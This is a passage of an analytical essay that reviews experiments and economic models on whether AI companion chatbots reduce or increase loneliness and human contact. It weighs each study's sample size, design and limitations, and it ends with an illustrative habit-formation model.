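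A dog can't agree that a friendship exists, so it doesn't meet Uhlaner's definition as she worded it. But a dog recognises its owner and depends on them for food and walks, so it gives a lonely person somebody to look after, which an AI companion doesn't. Looking after a pet doesn't necessarily relieve loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues cite reviews in which neither animal therapy nor robot pets significantly reduced loneliness, although other studies of older adults were more encouraging.

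Readers can also grow fond of a character in a novel and accept no replacement, but their feelings can't affect her. An AI companion is closer to a character who answers. It needs nothing from Ana, though, so most versions of the theory would place it somewhere between the novel and the dog.

### Television and time with other people

The definition doesn't establish that people are worse off without the missing properties. If they are, people with more relational goods should be more satisfied with their lives, and cheap entertainment at home could do harm by keeping people apart. Bruni and Luca Stanca looked for both effects in *Watching alone* (2008), using the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions. The World Database of Happiness entry *Bruni & Stanca (2006)* lists 259,947 respondents from 80 countries, interviewed face to face between 1990 and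 2004. Their average life satisfaction was 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Gui and Stanca report that time with parents and relatives was associated with a large gain in satisfaction, and time with friends with a smaller one. Time with colleagues or fellow churchgoers made no significant difference. This roughly fits the theory, because relatives are harder to replace than colleagues. Active volunteering, compared with only belonging to an organisation, was associated with about as much extra satisfaction as moving up a tenth of the income scale. People who watched more television also spent less time on social activities and volunteering.

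Causation in the second finding could run in either direction, since someone with nobody to see has more time for television. Bruni and Stanca tried to address this with instrumental variables, a method that needs a third variable that affects how much people watch but has no other connection with how much they socialise. According to Createquity's *Watching Alone* (2016), a review of the study, they chose how important people said television was to them. They predicted each person's viewing from that answer, then checked whether higher predicted viewing went with less social activity. They used the stated importance of friends and family in the same way to estimate the effect of social life on satisfaction.

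Neither variable seems well suited to this purpose. Someone who has lost touch with friends may come to consider television important, in which case the answer is a result of isolation. People who say that family matters a great deal may be more satisfied for reasons unrelated to the hours they spend with relatives. The findings held up under the procedure, but the procedure does little to remove the original doubt.

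Kataria and Regner (2011), in *A note on the relationship between television viewing and individual happiness*, object that Bruni and Stanca left the direct effect of television out of their equation for life satisfaction. People may enjoy what they watch, and that enjoyment could make up for some lost company. Kataria and Regner's own estimates showed little evidence that television makes people less happy in general. Createquity notes that their results also varied by country.

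Better evidence on television comes from West Germany, where new commercial channels in the late 1980s used spare frequencies on transmitters that the public broadcasters had built decades earlier. Whether a household could receive the channels depended on chance factors, such as hills between it and the transmitter. In *Television, Health, and Happiness*, Chadi and Hoffmann (2021) followed the same people before and after the signal arrived. Those in range watched more television and became more satisfied with their lives, with no measurable harm to their health. They may have made time for the extra viewing partly by doing less housework. In a 2015 survey, Chadi and Hoffmann still found that heavy viewers were less satisfied, and they conclude that unhappy people choose to watch more.

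The evidence that relational goods make people more satisfied is stronger than the evidence that television displaces those goods. Becchetti and colleagues used 21 rounds of a German survey that followed the same people, and allowed for the possibility that happier people socialise more. Gui and Stanca report that social activity still raised satisfaction, especially among women, older people and those with less education.

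Bruni and Stanca's larger claim is that rich countries fail to become happier because their citizens have less and less time for one another. Becker's theory gives a reason to expect this, because an hour with friends means giving up more pay as wages rise. But in a European survey that Gui and Stanca discuss, people with higher wages did not see their friends less. Their higher wages may let them afford more of everything, including time with friends.

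### The case for feeling heard

Technology has often separated a benefit from the company that used to come with it. Gui and Stanca give the examples of the microwave meal, which let people eat at a different time from their family, and the portable music player, which let them hear music without going to a concert. An AI companion could do the same for being listened to. Ana used to need a friend for that, and the friend also brought invitations, obligations and troubles of their own.

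Someone who thinks this is a good trade can accept that a companion supplies no relational goods but deny that people need them to feel less lonely. Loneliness is a feeling, so it may ease when Ana feels understood, no matter who or what is listening. De Freitas and colleagues call this "feeling heard" and define it as the perception that another has taken in one's thoughts and feelings with attention, empathy and respect.

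A four-week programme cited by De Freitas and colleagues provides some support for this. Trained callers telephoned people for about ten minutes at a time, two to five times a week, and loneliness fell. The callers were strangers doing a job, and they presumably provided most of the care. Replika's reviews on Apple's App Store also support this, though less reliably, because people who gave up on the app in its first week probably wrote few of them. Of all the reviews, 6.5% mentioned feeling heard, compared with 22% of those that mentioned loneliness.

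The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley doubts that a chatbot can do this. He told Osmonbekov that talking to one doesn't give people the "sense of being known by another person". Ana knows that her companion is software, and the comfort could fade whenever she thinks about it. But it might not, since people cry at films even though they know the actors are unharmed.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

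De Freitas and colleagues ran a series of experiments to test whether AI companions reduce loneliness. In April 2023 they recruited 601 people through an online work platform and had them spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, another person from the platform, or an AI that posed as a person, or else watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

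| How people spent the 15 minutes | Number analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| AI posing as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about 7 points after a chat with the AI companion and by about the same after a chat with a person, but it rose among those who did nothing. People also felt better after talking to the AI companion than they had predicted, so some who would benefit may never think of trying one.

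The groups were small because the researchers excluded more than half of the recruits, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey. Including them didn't change the results. But with about 50 people in each of the two main groups, a simple comparison can reliably detect only a difference of about 0.56 SD or more, and loneliness fell by only about 0.25 SD. Measuring people twice makes the experiment more sensitive, but it could still have missed a worthwhile advantage of human conversation. The fall after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance, but that alone doesn't establish that a chatbot works better than a video.

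Only 37% of the people who talked to the disguised AI believed it was human, and the researchers analysed only those people. Their loneliness fell by about 10 points. This is weak evidence about whether believing that a person is listening helps, because people who are easily fooled may differ from those who aren't.

A year later the team ran a longer experiment with GPT-4. For a week, 314 people chatted with the companion for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after each session, while 362 others did not chat and rated their loneliness once a day. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a change of 0.2 SD, and it fell on all seven days. Over the whole week, ratings after a chat were lower than the comparison group's, and the difference was significant on four of the days.

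The relief doesn't seem to have built up. Loneliness declined through the week in both groups, perhaps because people liked having somebody check on them, and the gap between the groups didn't widen. De Freitas and colleagues' main comparison used the ratings that people gave straight after chatting. A direct test of lasting benefit would compare the two groups just before the users' final session, when the previous day's chat had had time to wear off. Users' loneliness before each session averaged 36.6 over the week, similar to the 33 to 37 that the comparison group reported on the days for which the working paper gives figures. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), describes the effect in its abstract as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

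To find out why the chats helped, the team gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was the caring companion, one was a formal assistant that offered no emotional response, and one could help only with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, but didn't change significantly with the limited bot. People rated how heard they felt on a 100-point scale, and the ratings were 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited bot.

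In a statistical model, feeling heard accounted for 6.1 of the 6.6 points between the companion and the assistant. How well the chatbot managed the conversation also mattered, but less than half as much. Because the experiment assigned people to chatbots at random, it shows that a caring style reduces loneliness. The evidence that feeling heard is the reason is weaker, because people answered the questions about loneliness and about feeling heard after the chat. Someone whose mood had lifted for another reason might have rated the chatbot a better listener.

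In a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only afterwards, in case asking beforehand had prompted people to think about it. Users of the companion scored 25.6 and users of the limited bot scored 36.9. The published version adds that neither distraction nor talking about oneself is enough to explain the effect.

### Two weeks with a classmate

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and their colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked whether such relief lasts. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student. Others texted "Sam", a chatbot designed to be as supportive a friend as possible. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All completed the UCLA Loneliness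 Scale before the start and again on day 15.

Loneliness fell only among the students who texted one another, by around nine per cent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who talked to Sam were about as lonely as those who kept the journal, although they reported less negative mood after chatting than the journal writers did after writing.

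*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the chatbot, Sam, relieved loneliness less than human partners did, even though it expressed more empathy and engagement. Both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. When the experiment ended, a third of those in the human group swapped contact details, while very few of Sam's users kept chatting.

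The human partners had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, and they lived among thousands of potential friends. Dunn accepts that a companion might do more for isolated people, such as some older adults.

The result for Sam is also less certain than it sounds. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 99 students, and a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 SD or larger. Even with ratings from before and after, the study could easily have missed a lasting benefit of 0.1 SD.

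### How both results can be true

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt minutes after a chat, while the UBC team asked participants on day 15 how lonely they still felt. Suppose that a chat lowers Ana's loneliness by 6 points and that half of the relief wears off every three hours. A day later, only about 0.02 points of relief remain, so after two weeks of daily chats she is almost exactly as lonely as before. Suppose instead that she talks with a classmate every day, and that each conversation gives her the same temporary relief plus a lasting drop of a third of a point. After two weeks she is nearly 5 points less lonely. In Gui and Stanca's terms, the companion supplies a consumption good, and the classmate supplies both a consumption good and some capital. This account fits the better mood that Sam's users reported after their chats and the finding that the gap did not widen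 during De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study.

The experiments also used different kinds of human partner. Participants in De Freitas and colleagues' study talked to an anonymous worker they would never meet again. By Uhlaner's definition, an exchange like that hardly counts as relational, so the AI companion matched the kind of human conversation that has least to offer. The UBC students texted the same classmate every day. Both had just started university, and they could become friends or invite each other to a study group.

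Differences in how much people chatted may explain some of the disagreement. Online participants spent 15 minutes on each chat, and those who sent more messages felt slightly more relief. A student who sent Sam four or five messages a day may have had less time to feel the benefits. The people also differed, since the online participants were about 40 on average and probably few of them were going through a change as large as starting university.

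Li's explanation is that the students needed to give support as well as receive it. With a chatbot, she says, "you never have the chance to give something back". This is very close to the reciprocity that Bruni and Nussbaum regard as essential. The messages are consistent with Li's explanation, but the team didn't test it. That would take an experiment that varied only the chance to give support, for example by pairing students and asking only one of each pair to do the comforting. The telephone programme is some evidence against the idea, because loneliness fell there despite little obvious opportunity to give anything back.

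The students' results count against the simplest case for feeling heard, which is that receiving empathy is enough for a lasting effect. If it were, Sam's users should have done best. A defender could reply that empathy in the text isn't the same as feeling heard, and that people may discount kind words from a machine. The other explanations, such as the invitations a classmate can offer or the meeting in the laboratory, are no better tested than Li's. Researchers could study a chatbot that asks its users for advice. If helping it made them less lonely two weeks later, feeling useful might be enough, even when the advice helps nobody.

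Both teams judged companionship by how people felt. The French trial also counted meals and meetings, and Osmonbekov reports that people who talked to an AI every day ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

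## Experiments that add or remove AI conversation

Researchers can test whether AI company keeps people apart by getting some people to talk to an AI more or less than they otherwise would, then comparing how often they see others. Four teams reported such trials in 2025 and 2026. In the two most recent, AI use made people lonelier and reduced their contact with others. The other two teams found no significant effect, but one had too few participants to detect a small effect, and the other gave every participant a chatbot, so it had no comparison group without one.

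### A daily conversation for four weeks

The French trial is the largest of the four. Half the participants had a daily conversation with an AI about personal matters, and the rest carried on as usual. According to Osmonbekov, 12,365 people took part, more than the 10,000 the economists had planned for. They came from the survey company Bilendi's online panel. The conversations took place between 26 January and 28 February 2026, according to the trial's entry in a public register, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026). Both groups were to keep a private tally of the days on which they discussed personal matters with an AI. Keeping a tally might make people dwell on their loneliness, but it shouldn't explain a difference between the groups because both had the same task.

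*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports that the instruction substantially increased people's social and emotional use of AI. It also made them lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed. They ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family. These results fit the substitution hypothesis in the economists' plan and count against the idea that talking to an AI helps people put more into their relationships.

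The economists call the effects "consistently adverse", which describes their direction rather than their size. In a trial this large, a difference of only about 0.04 SD would be statistically significant. With an SD of 2.5 points, as before, that is a tenth of a point on the 0-to-10 loneliness scale. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week also has an SD of 2.5, it is one extra dinner alone every ten weeks. The true effects may be much larger, but their consistent direction doesn't show that daily chats do much harm to any one person.

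The average effect understates the effect on people who followed the instruction, because it includes people who ignored it. Suppose the instruction led half the group to have regular personal chats that they wouldn't otherwise have had, and the whole group became 0.05 SD lonelier on average. If nothing changed for the other half, the half who chatted became 0.1 SD lonelier. The economists never saw the conversations, so the only evidence of who complied is the number of days that participants reported at the end.

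Dropouts could also distort the result. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose a fifth of their participants, but in a pilot study with 1,000 people, the instruction did not make people more likely to leave. If people who disliked the chats left the main trial, those who remained would look better off than the full group, which would hide harm.

The economists planned to measure about a dozen aspects of well-being and social life, enough that one or two could easily look significant by chance. They committed in advance to a statistical correction that sets a stricter standard for testing several related outcomes. Chance results would also tend to point in different directions, but the outcomes aren't independent. Someone who feels low on the day of the final survey may give worse answers about loneliness, happiness and life in general, though mood has less effect on a count of dinners.

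### How pleasant chats can leave people lonelier

Osmonbekov reports that the people who became lonelier rated their chats as more pleasant, on average, than the comparison group did, and takes this to mean that the chats went better than they would have with a human. But the question in the economists' plan was about personal conversations with AI, so it probably compares chats that the trial required with chats that people in the comparison group chose to have. People who turn to a chatbot unprompted may do so mainly after a bad day, when they are unlikely to enjoy any conversation much.

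A pleasant chat can still leave people worse off because its benefits and harms come at different times. De Freitas and colleagues found momentary relief after each use, whereas the French economists asked about loneliness after four weeks. Suppose again that a chat lowers Ana's loneliness by 6 points out of 100 and that half of the relief wears off every three hours. The relief then averages about 1 point over the day. If her new habit also leads her to see her friends a little less, and this makes her 2 points lonelier all the time, she is worse off overall even though she feels better after every chat. She may not notice what she has lost, because she won't know about an invitation that a friend would have made if she had called.

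Chatting with an AI for ten minutes a day takes 70 minutes a week. If people took that time from their leisure in the proportions found in American time diaries, they would lose about 8 minutes of socialising a week. Any sizeable effect on how often they went out to dinner would therefore have to come from a change in what they felt like doing.

Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people "slightly less inclined to go out, call somebody, or have dinner". In that case, Ana would feel worse and withdraw. Alternatively, the chat might satisfy her wish to talk just enough that she stays in and doesn't ring anyone. She would feel well enough at first, but become lonelier as her friendships weakened. Without transcripts of the conversations, it is hard to tell which happened more often.

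The economists also planned to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a week. Economists often use this amount to measure how much a product benefits its users, but it can mislead when people notice the comfort of a chat and not its harm. Fréget and colleagues predicted that the amount might rise if the conversations helped people, but also if they only kept people dwelling on their problems, so a higher amount would not have counted as evidence that people were better off.

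### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues took the opposite approach and paid daily ChatGPT users to stop using it. Dora Zhao, a doctoral student at Stanford University, explained why to Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*. Many earlier experiments had looked at what happens when people start using AI. Assistants were already common when her team began planning, and they wanted to study the effects of sustained use.

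The 625 participants lived in the United States and had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. They first sorted people by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, so that the two groups would be alike in both respects. An extension in each participant's browser blocked 36 AI services. It also checked the participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device, so it could detect someone using ChatGPT on a phone. Participants who kept to the ban earned a bonus of $80 for 14 days or $5.71 for one day, which is the same daily rate.

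The comparison group was banned from using AI for only one day of the fortnight, so that both groups would feel they were in a study about giving up AI. This made it harder for people to guess what the researchers expected and adjust their answers. The researchers also hoped that similar numbers would drop out of each group.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the long-ban group than in the short-ban group. The long-ban group also had more in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and felt more social support (0.10 SD). They were somewhat more satisfied with their social interactions, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Working time, mood and general well-being didn't change significantly.

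The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Dolan points out that the team chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.30 SD or more. They could detect a smaller one because they measured each person's loneliness five times, which averages out some of the noise. But when a study is barely large enough to detect an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too high, because lower ones miss the threshold.

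Despite the researchers' precautions, only 74% of the short-ban group completed the survey at the end of the fortnight, compared with about 86% of the long-ban group, probably because $80 was a stronger incentive to stay than $5.71. This would exaggerate the benefit of the ban if the extra people who left the short-ban group were becoming less lonely. To account for the whole effect, though, their loneliness would have had to fall by roughly 0.7 SD more than that of the people who stayed. That is a very large difference for two weeks, so uneven dropout could have inflated the result but probably doesn't explain all of it. Zhao and colleagues also got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropouts.

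Among those who finished, 81% of the long-ban group and 92% of the short-ban group appeared to keep to the rules, based on the software and their own reports. The main comparison includes people who broke the ban, so the effect of actually going without AI may be slightly larger than 0.10 SD.

### Asking people instead

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so the ban took away very little companionship. If it brought people together, it probably did so mainly by removing everyday help that they could also get from one another.

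Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. A practical question can lead to a longer conversation. If Ana calls her mother to ask how long to roast a chicken, they may talk for half an hour, mostly about other things. If she asks ChatGPT instead, she gets the answer in seconds and may never realize she missed that conversation.

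Zhao and colleagues asked people in the long-ban group how their social lives had changed, and used software to sort the answers by theme. About 42% described improvements, another 42% noticed little or no change, and 9% described mixed or negative changes. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI, while 18.8% spoke of seeking out company or staying longer in conversations. 9.2% credited more free time or fewer distractions from their devices, and 8.5% felt more present when talking to others.

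Time away from screens might therefore explain part of the effect. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier trials in which people who gave up social media did more with others offline and felt better. If using any screen less has this effect, then the time people spend reading ChatGPT's answers to practical questions matters more than the answers themselves. But people may not report small exchanges they hardly noticed, so more than 7.7% may have asked a person instead.

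The researchers found no significant change in working time during the ban, and people interacted more. If AI assistants had been giving people more time for friends by helping them finish work earlier, the ban should have lengthened the working day and left less time for socialising. Perhaps AI had made participants more productive without shortening their hours, or they put off tasks that were slower without it until the ban was over.

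The researchers checked whether loneliness fell because people saw others more. Participants who were socialising more and enjoying it more at the halfway point, after one week, tended to be less lonely after two. In the statistical model, greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for a fall of about 0.05 SD in loneliness, and more time spent socialising for about 0.03 SD. But only the ban was assigned at random, so the link may have another cause. Someone who cheered up for an unrelated reason in the first week might have gone out more and also felt less lonely later.

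### Nine ways to use a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it did not differ significantly between the conditions.

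The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether chatbots affect loneliness or human contact. If a few minutes a day with ChatGPT had made everyone 0.2 SD lonelier, the nine groups would still have looked the same. The trial can show whether voice has more effect than text, or whether talking about feelings has more effect than talking about history.

The people assigned to non-personal conversation may not be a good substitute for such a group, because the Stanford results suggest that non-personal use can also reduce human contact. If it does, comparing personal with non-personal conversation would miss any effect the two share. The comparison also has only about 327 people on each side, enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.22 SD without further adjustment.

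*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) summarises a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which participants as a whole became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Both changes could have happened anyway, for example because of the time of year. Participants who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and socialised less, but they chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to chat for longer.

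### Replika against word games

Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, included a comparison group that was not assigned a chatbot. They recruited 183 people through an online research platform and randomly assigned them to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots from the start and end of each session and completed an average of 6.6 days a week.

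Word games also take ten minutes alone, so the comparison excludes any effect of losing that time. It measures only what a conversation with a companion does beyond a similar activity that involves typing words into a screen. In the French trial, by contrast, the comparison group could spend the time however they liked, including with friends.

Among the 155 people who finished, 78 in one group and 77 in the other, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference in loneliness, in a general measure of social health, or in how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. In UBC's student experiment, a chatbot also did not reduce loneliness after two weeks, though it eased negative mood. But Guingrich and Graziano's trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 SD or larger, more than four times the change in loneliness in the Stanford trial. If Replika's true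 effect were 0.1 SD, a trial of this size would have about a one in ten chance of detecting it. A simple comparison would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance.

The finding makes a large effect unlikely, at least for people who use Replika for ten minutes a day over three weeks. This is useful because many of the hopes and fears about companion apps involve large effects. It is not evidence against the small effects found in the more recent trials.

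The groups did differ on one measure. After one and two weeks, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company. They averaged 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, compared with 1.46 among the people playing word games. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The stronger wish might mean that chatting with Replika made people keener to see their friends, which would make the two kinds of company complements. But someone who says "I want or need company right now" may just feel short of it. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that the stronger wish led to better relationships.

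They also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had daily social or emotional conversations with a chatbot and 60 used AI and the internet as usual. The people who chatted grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they increasingly said that they liked spending time with others. This is mildly encouraging, although people who like company more don't necessarily spend more time with others. The trial was also about as small as the Replika one.

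| Trial | People | Days | What the researchers compared | Loneliness | Contact with people | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 | A daily personal chat with an AI, or usual habits | Rose | More dinners alone | 0.06 SD, as planned |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 | No AI assistants for 14 days, or for one day | Fell by 0.10 SD; 0.16 SD lower two weeks after the ban | In-person interactions rose by 0.18 SD | 0.30 SD, as planned; less with repeated measurements |
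| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 28 | Nine ways of talking to ChatGPT | No significant difference | No significant difference | About 0.22 SD between types of conversation |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 | Replika, or word games | No significant difference | No significant difference in reported effects on relationships | About 0.45 SD |

### Adding AI and taking it away

The French economists added personal conversation with an AI to the lives of ordinary adults, who became lonelier and ate alone more often. The Stanford team removed all AI assistance from people who relied on it daily, mostly for practical tasks, and those people became less lonely and saw others more. The results appear to agree, but they could have different causes. The French effect could come from confiding in an AI, and the American effect from no longer asking it for practical help, such as recipes. If so, the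 trials are evidence of two different ways AI can reduce human contact, and neither confirms the other's explanation.

The ban comes close to the economic test for a substitute, which is whether human contact rises when the price of AI rises. For two weeks, participants who broke the rules could lose an $80 bonus. Human contact went up, so for these people AI assistants were a substitute for it, even though few of them had been using AI for company. A small increase in price might not have the same effect, since people could give up their least useful chats first.

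Removing AI can also have effects that don't reflect how people lived before they had it. Participants' daily reports suggest that the effects of the ban grew during the two-week trial. The differences in how many people they interacted with and how long they spent socialising both widened. The difference in socialising time wasn't statistically significant when averaged over the whole period, but if it grew steadily at the estimated rate, it went from about zero at the start to about 0.3 SD by the end. People may need time to rebuild habits of seeing one another. A two-week trial would overstate the lasting effect if people instead asked colleagues for help in the first days, then stopped once they went back to search engines.

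Two weeks after the ban, people who had gone without AI for 14 days were still less lonely than the others, by 0.16 SD. This is larger than the 0.10 SD difference found during the ban, but the margins of error overlap so much that loneliness may not have fallen further. It is more puzzling that the benefit persisted after people could use AI again. If loneliness depended only on current AI use, it should have started to return.

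One explanation is that people kept using AI less. They reported this in the follow-up survey, although the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Another explanation is that the ban left them with stronger relationships, which would be capital goods in Gui and Stanca's terms. For example, a colleague whom Ana asked for advice during the ban may be easier to approach afterwards, and may start coming to her. Uneven dropout could also have contributed, since only 442 of the original 625 answered the follow-up survey.

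The ban reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but their daily minutes of use made no difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways, and studies that follow the same users for a year could better separate these explanations. If the researchers are right about routine, trials that introduce newcomers to AI for a month will miss much of its effect. Such trials will also become harder to run as more people use AI.

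### Telling people to chat

The French participants had to talk to an AI about their feelings every day, whether or not they had anything to discuss, while most people who do this choose whether and when. The experiment therefore measured the effect of chatting on people who were told to, which could differ a great deal from the effect on people who would have chatted anyway.

Suppose researchers tell 1,000 people to confide in an AI every day. Of these, 200 already do, and it makes them 0.2 SD less lonely. The other 800 would never choose to, but half of them follow the instruction and become 0.2 SD lonelier. The comparison group also contains about 200 people who already confide in an AI, so their benefit cancels out. The researchers find that the instruction made the group 0.08 SD lonelier on average. This is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that AI companions harm the people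 who choose them.

The error could also go the other way, with instructed use doing less harm than chosen use. People who choose a companion may use it when they would otherwise have called a friend, while people told to use one may treat the chat as a chore and still go out in the evening as usual.

Participants in the Replika trial used the app almost every day while the researchers were paying them. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, only 22% of the Replika users who responded said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of respondents who had played word games. This is some evidence against the worry that a few weeks with a companion will hook most people. But it also suggests that the trial mainly measured Replika's effect on people who didn't much want it, and they may be the least likely to be helped or harmed.

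The Stanford team avoided this problem by studying people who already used AI by choice. But participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who would have demanded more, perhaps because a companion was the only one they could talk to at night. The results apply to people who use ChatGPT every day but can do without it for two weeks in exchange for a modest payment.

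None of the four teams gave a random half of its participants a free subscription to a good companion app and let them use it as they liked. Such a trial could come closer to ordinary use. Any difference in human contact between the two halves would come from people who used the app because it had become cheaper, and their response to the lower price is what matters for deciding whether AI companionship and human contact are substitutes.

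### Relying on what people report

All four teams measured loneliness and social life by asking participants, who knew whether they were using AI or going without it. Someone who has read that chatbots isolate people might report more loneliness after a month of chatting, and less after two weeks without ChatGPT, even if their actual loneliness had not changed. Both errors would push the results in the direction the French and American researchers found, so the agreement between the two trials is weaker evidence than it would be if their likely errors ran in opposite directions.

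Two details count against this explanation. The Americans who gave up AI for two weeks reported no significant improvement in mood or general well-being, though people who believed in the benefits of a break would presumably have expected both to improve. The French participants described their conversations as pleasant, which they would not have done if they were trying to show that chatbots are bad for them.

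Participants' answers about their own behaviour can still be wrong. In the Stanford follow-up, the long-ban group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the others. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups didn't differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records cover only part of the sample, and some people may have been using other assistants less. But people who have just spent two weeks avoiding AI may also want to believe they have changed.

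In the Replika trial, participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends. Yet they scored no better on a questionnaire about social health, which covered topics such as the quality of their friendships and whether they had support in a crisis. After the first week, people who saw the word games as more humanlike were also more likely to say that the games had helped their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano think that treating a chatbot as human lets habits carry over into dealings with people, but part of the pattern may come from some people giving generous answers to every question.

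Counts of dinners and meetings are harder to inflate than opinions about whether a chatbot has helped, but they still depend on memory. The audio recorders that Mehl and Pfeifer used to count spoken words would be a better check. If people who give up AI ask one another more questions, the recordings should contain more conversation, including short exchanges that people would forget to report.

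## Habit and withdrawal over months

The longest of these trials lasted four weeks, which is too short for most friendships to fade. Over a year or more, Ana's habit of turning to the companion in the evenings could change how she wants to spend them, and friends she has stopped calling may stop calling her. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, researcher Yutong Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack", a quick fix for loneliness that lacks what people need in the long run. The fear is that this becomes a vicious circle in which lonely people turn to AI, see less of others and become even lonelier.

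### How a habit builds while friendships fade

Economists use the word "stock" for something that builds up with use and wears away without it. Ana has two stocks that matter here. Her habit, K, is how accustomed she is to talking to AI. Her social capital, R, is the state of her friendships, including how at ease she feels in company. Suppose we measure both in hours a week and update them every four months:

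next K = (K + A) / 2

next R = (R + H) / 2

A is the number of hours she spends with AI each week, and H is her weekly hours of human contact. Her habit would halve every four months if she stopped using the companion, and her social capital would halve at the same rate if she saw nobody.

The stocks then affect what she does:

A = 1 + K/2 + (4 − R)/2

H = 2 + R/2 − A/4

Even without a habit, Ana would spend an hour a week with the companion. Habit adds to this, and so does any fall in her social capital below its starting level of 4. She sees people more when her friendships are in good shape, and each hour with the companion immediately reduces her time with people by 15 minutes. All these numbers are invented, and using the last one means assuming that the companion is a substitute for human contact from the start.

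| Months | Habit at the start | Social capital at the start | Hours a week with AI | Hours a week with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 1–4 | 0 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.75 |
| 5–8 | 0.50 | 3.88 | 1.31 | 3.61 |
| 9–12 | 0.91 | 3.74 | 1.58 | 3.48 |
| 13–16 | 1.24 | 3.61 | 1.82 | 3.35 |
| 17–20 | 1.53 | 3.48 | 2.03 | 3.23 |
| 21–24 | 1.78 | 3.36 | 2.21 | 3.13 |
| Eventually | 4.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

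A month-long trial would show Ana spending 15 minutes less a week with people. The loss would grow to 52 minutes a week by the end of the second year and eventually to two hours, even though neither the companion nor her tastes had changed. If she gave up the companion after two years, she would at first see people for only about 3.6 hours a week, because her friendships would need time to recover.

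Half of the eventual loss happens because Ana turns to AI more as her friendships weaken. If she did not, she would settle at two hours a week with AI and three with people.

The same rules can also describe a companion that helps. Suppose each hour with it adds 15 minutes of human contact, perhaps because it encourages her to accept invitations. She would end up with about 4.7 hours of contact and 1.3 hours with AI, because she would need it less as her friendships grew. She would gain 40 minutes of contact a week, compared with a loss of two hours in the harmful case. If people turn to AI when they lack company, this feedback increases the harm from a bad companion and limits the benefit from a good one.

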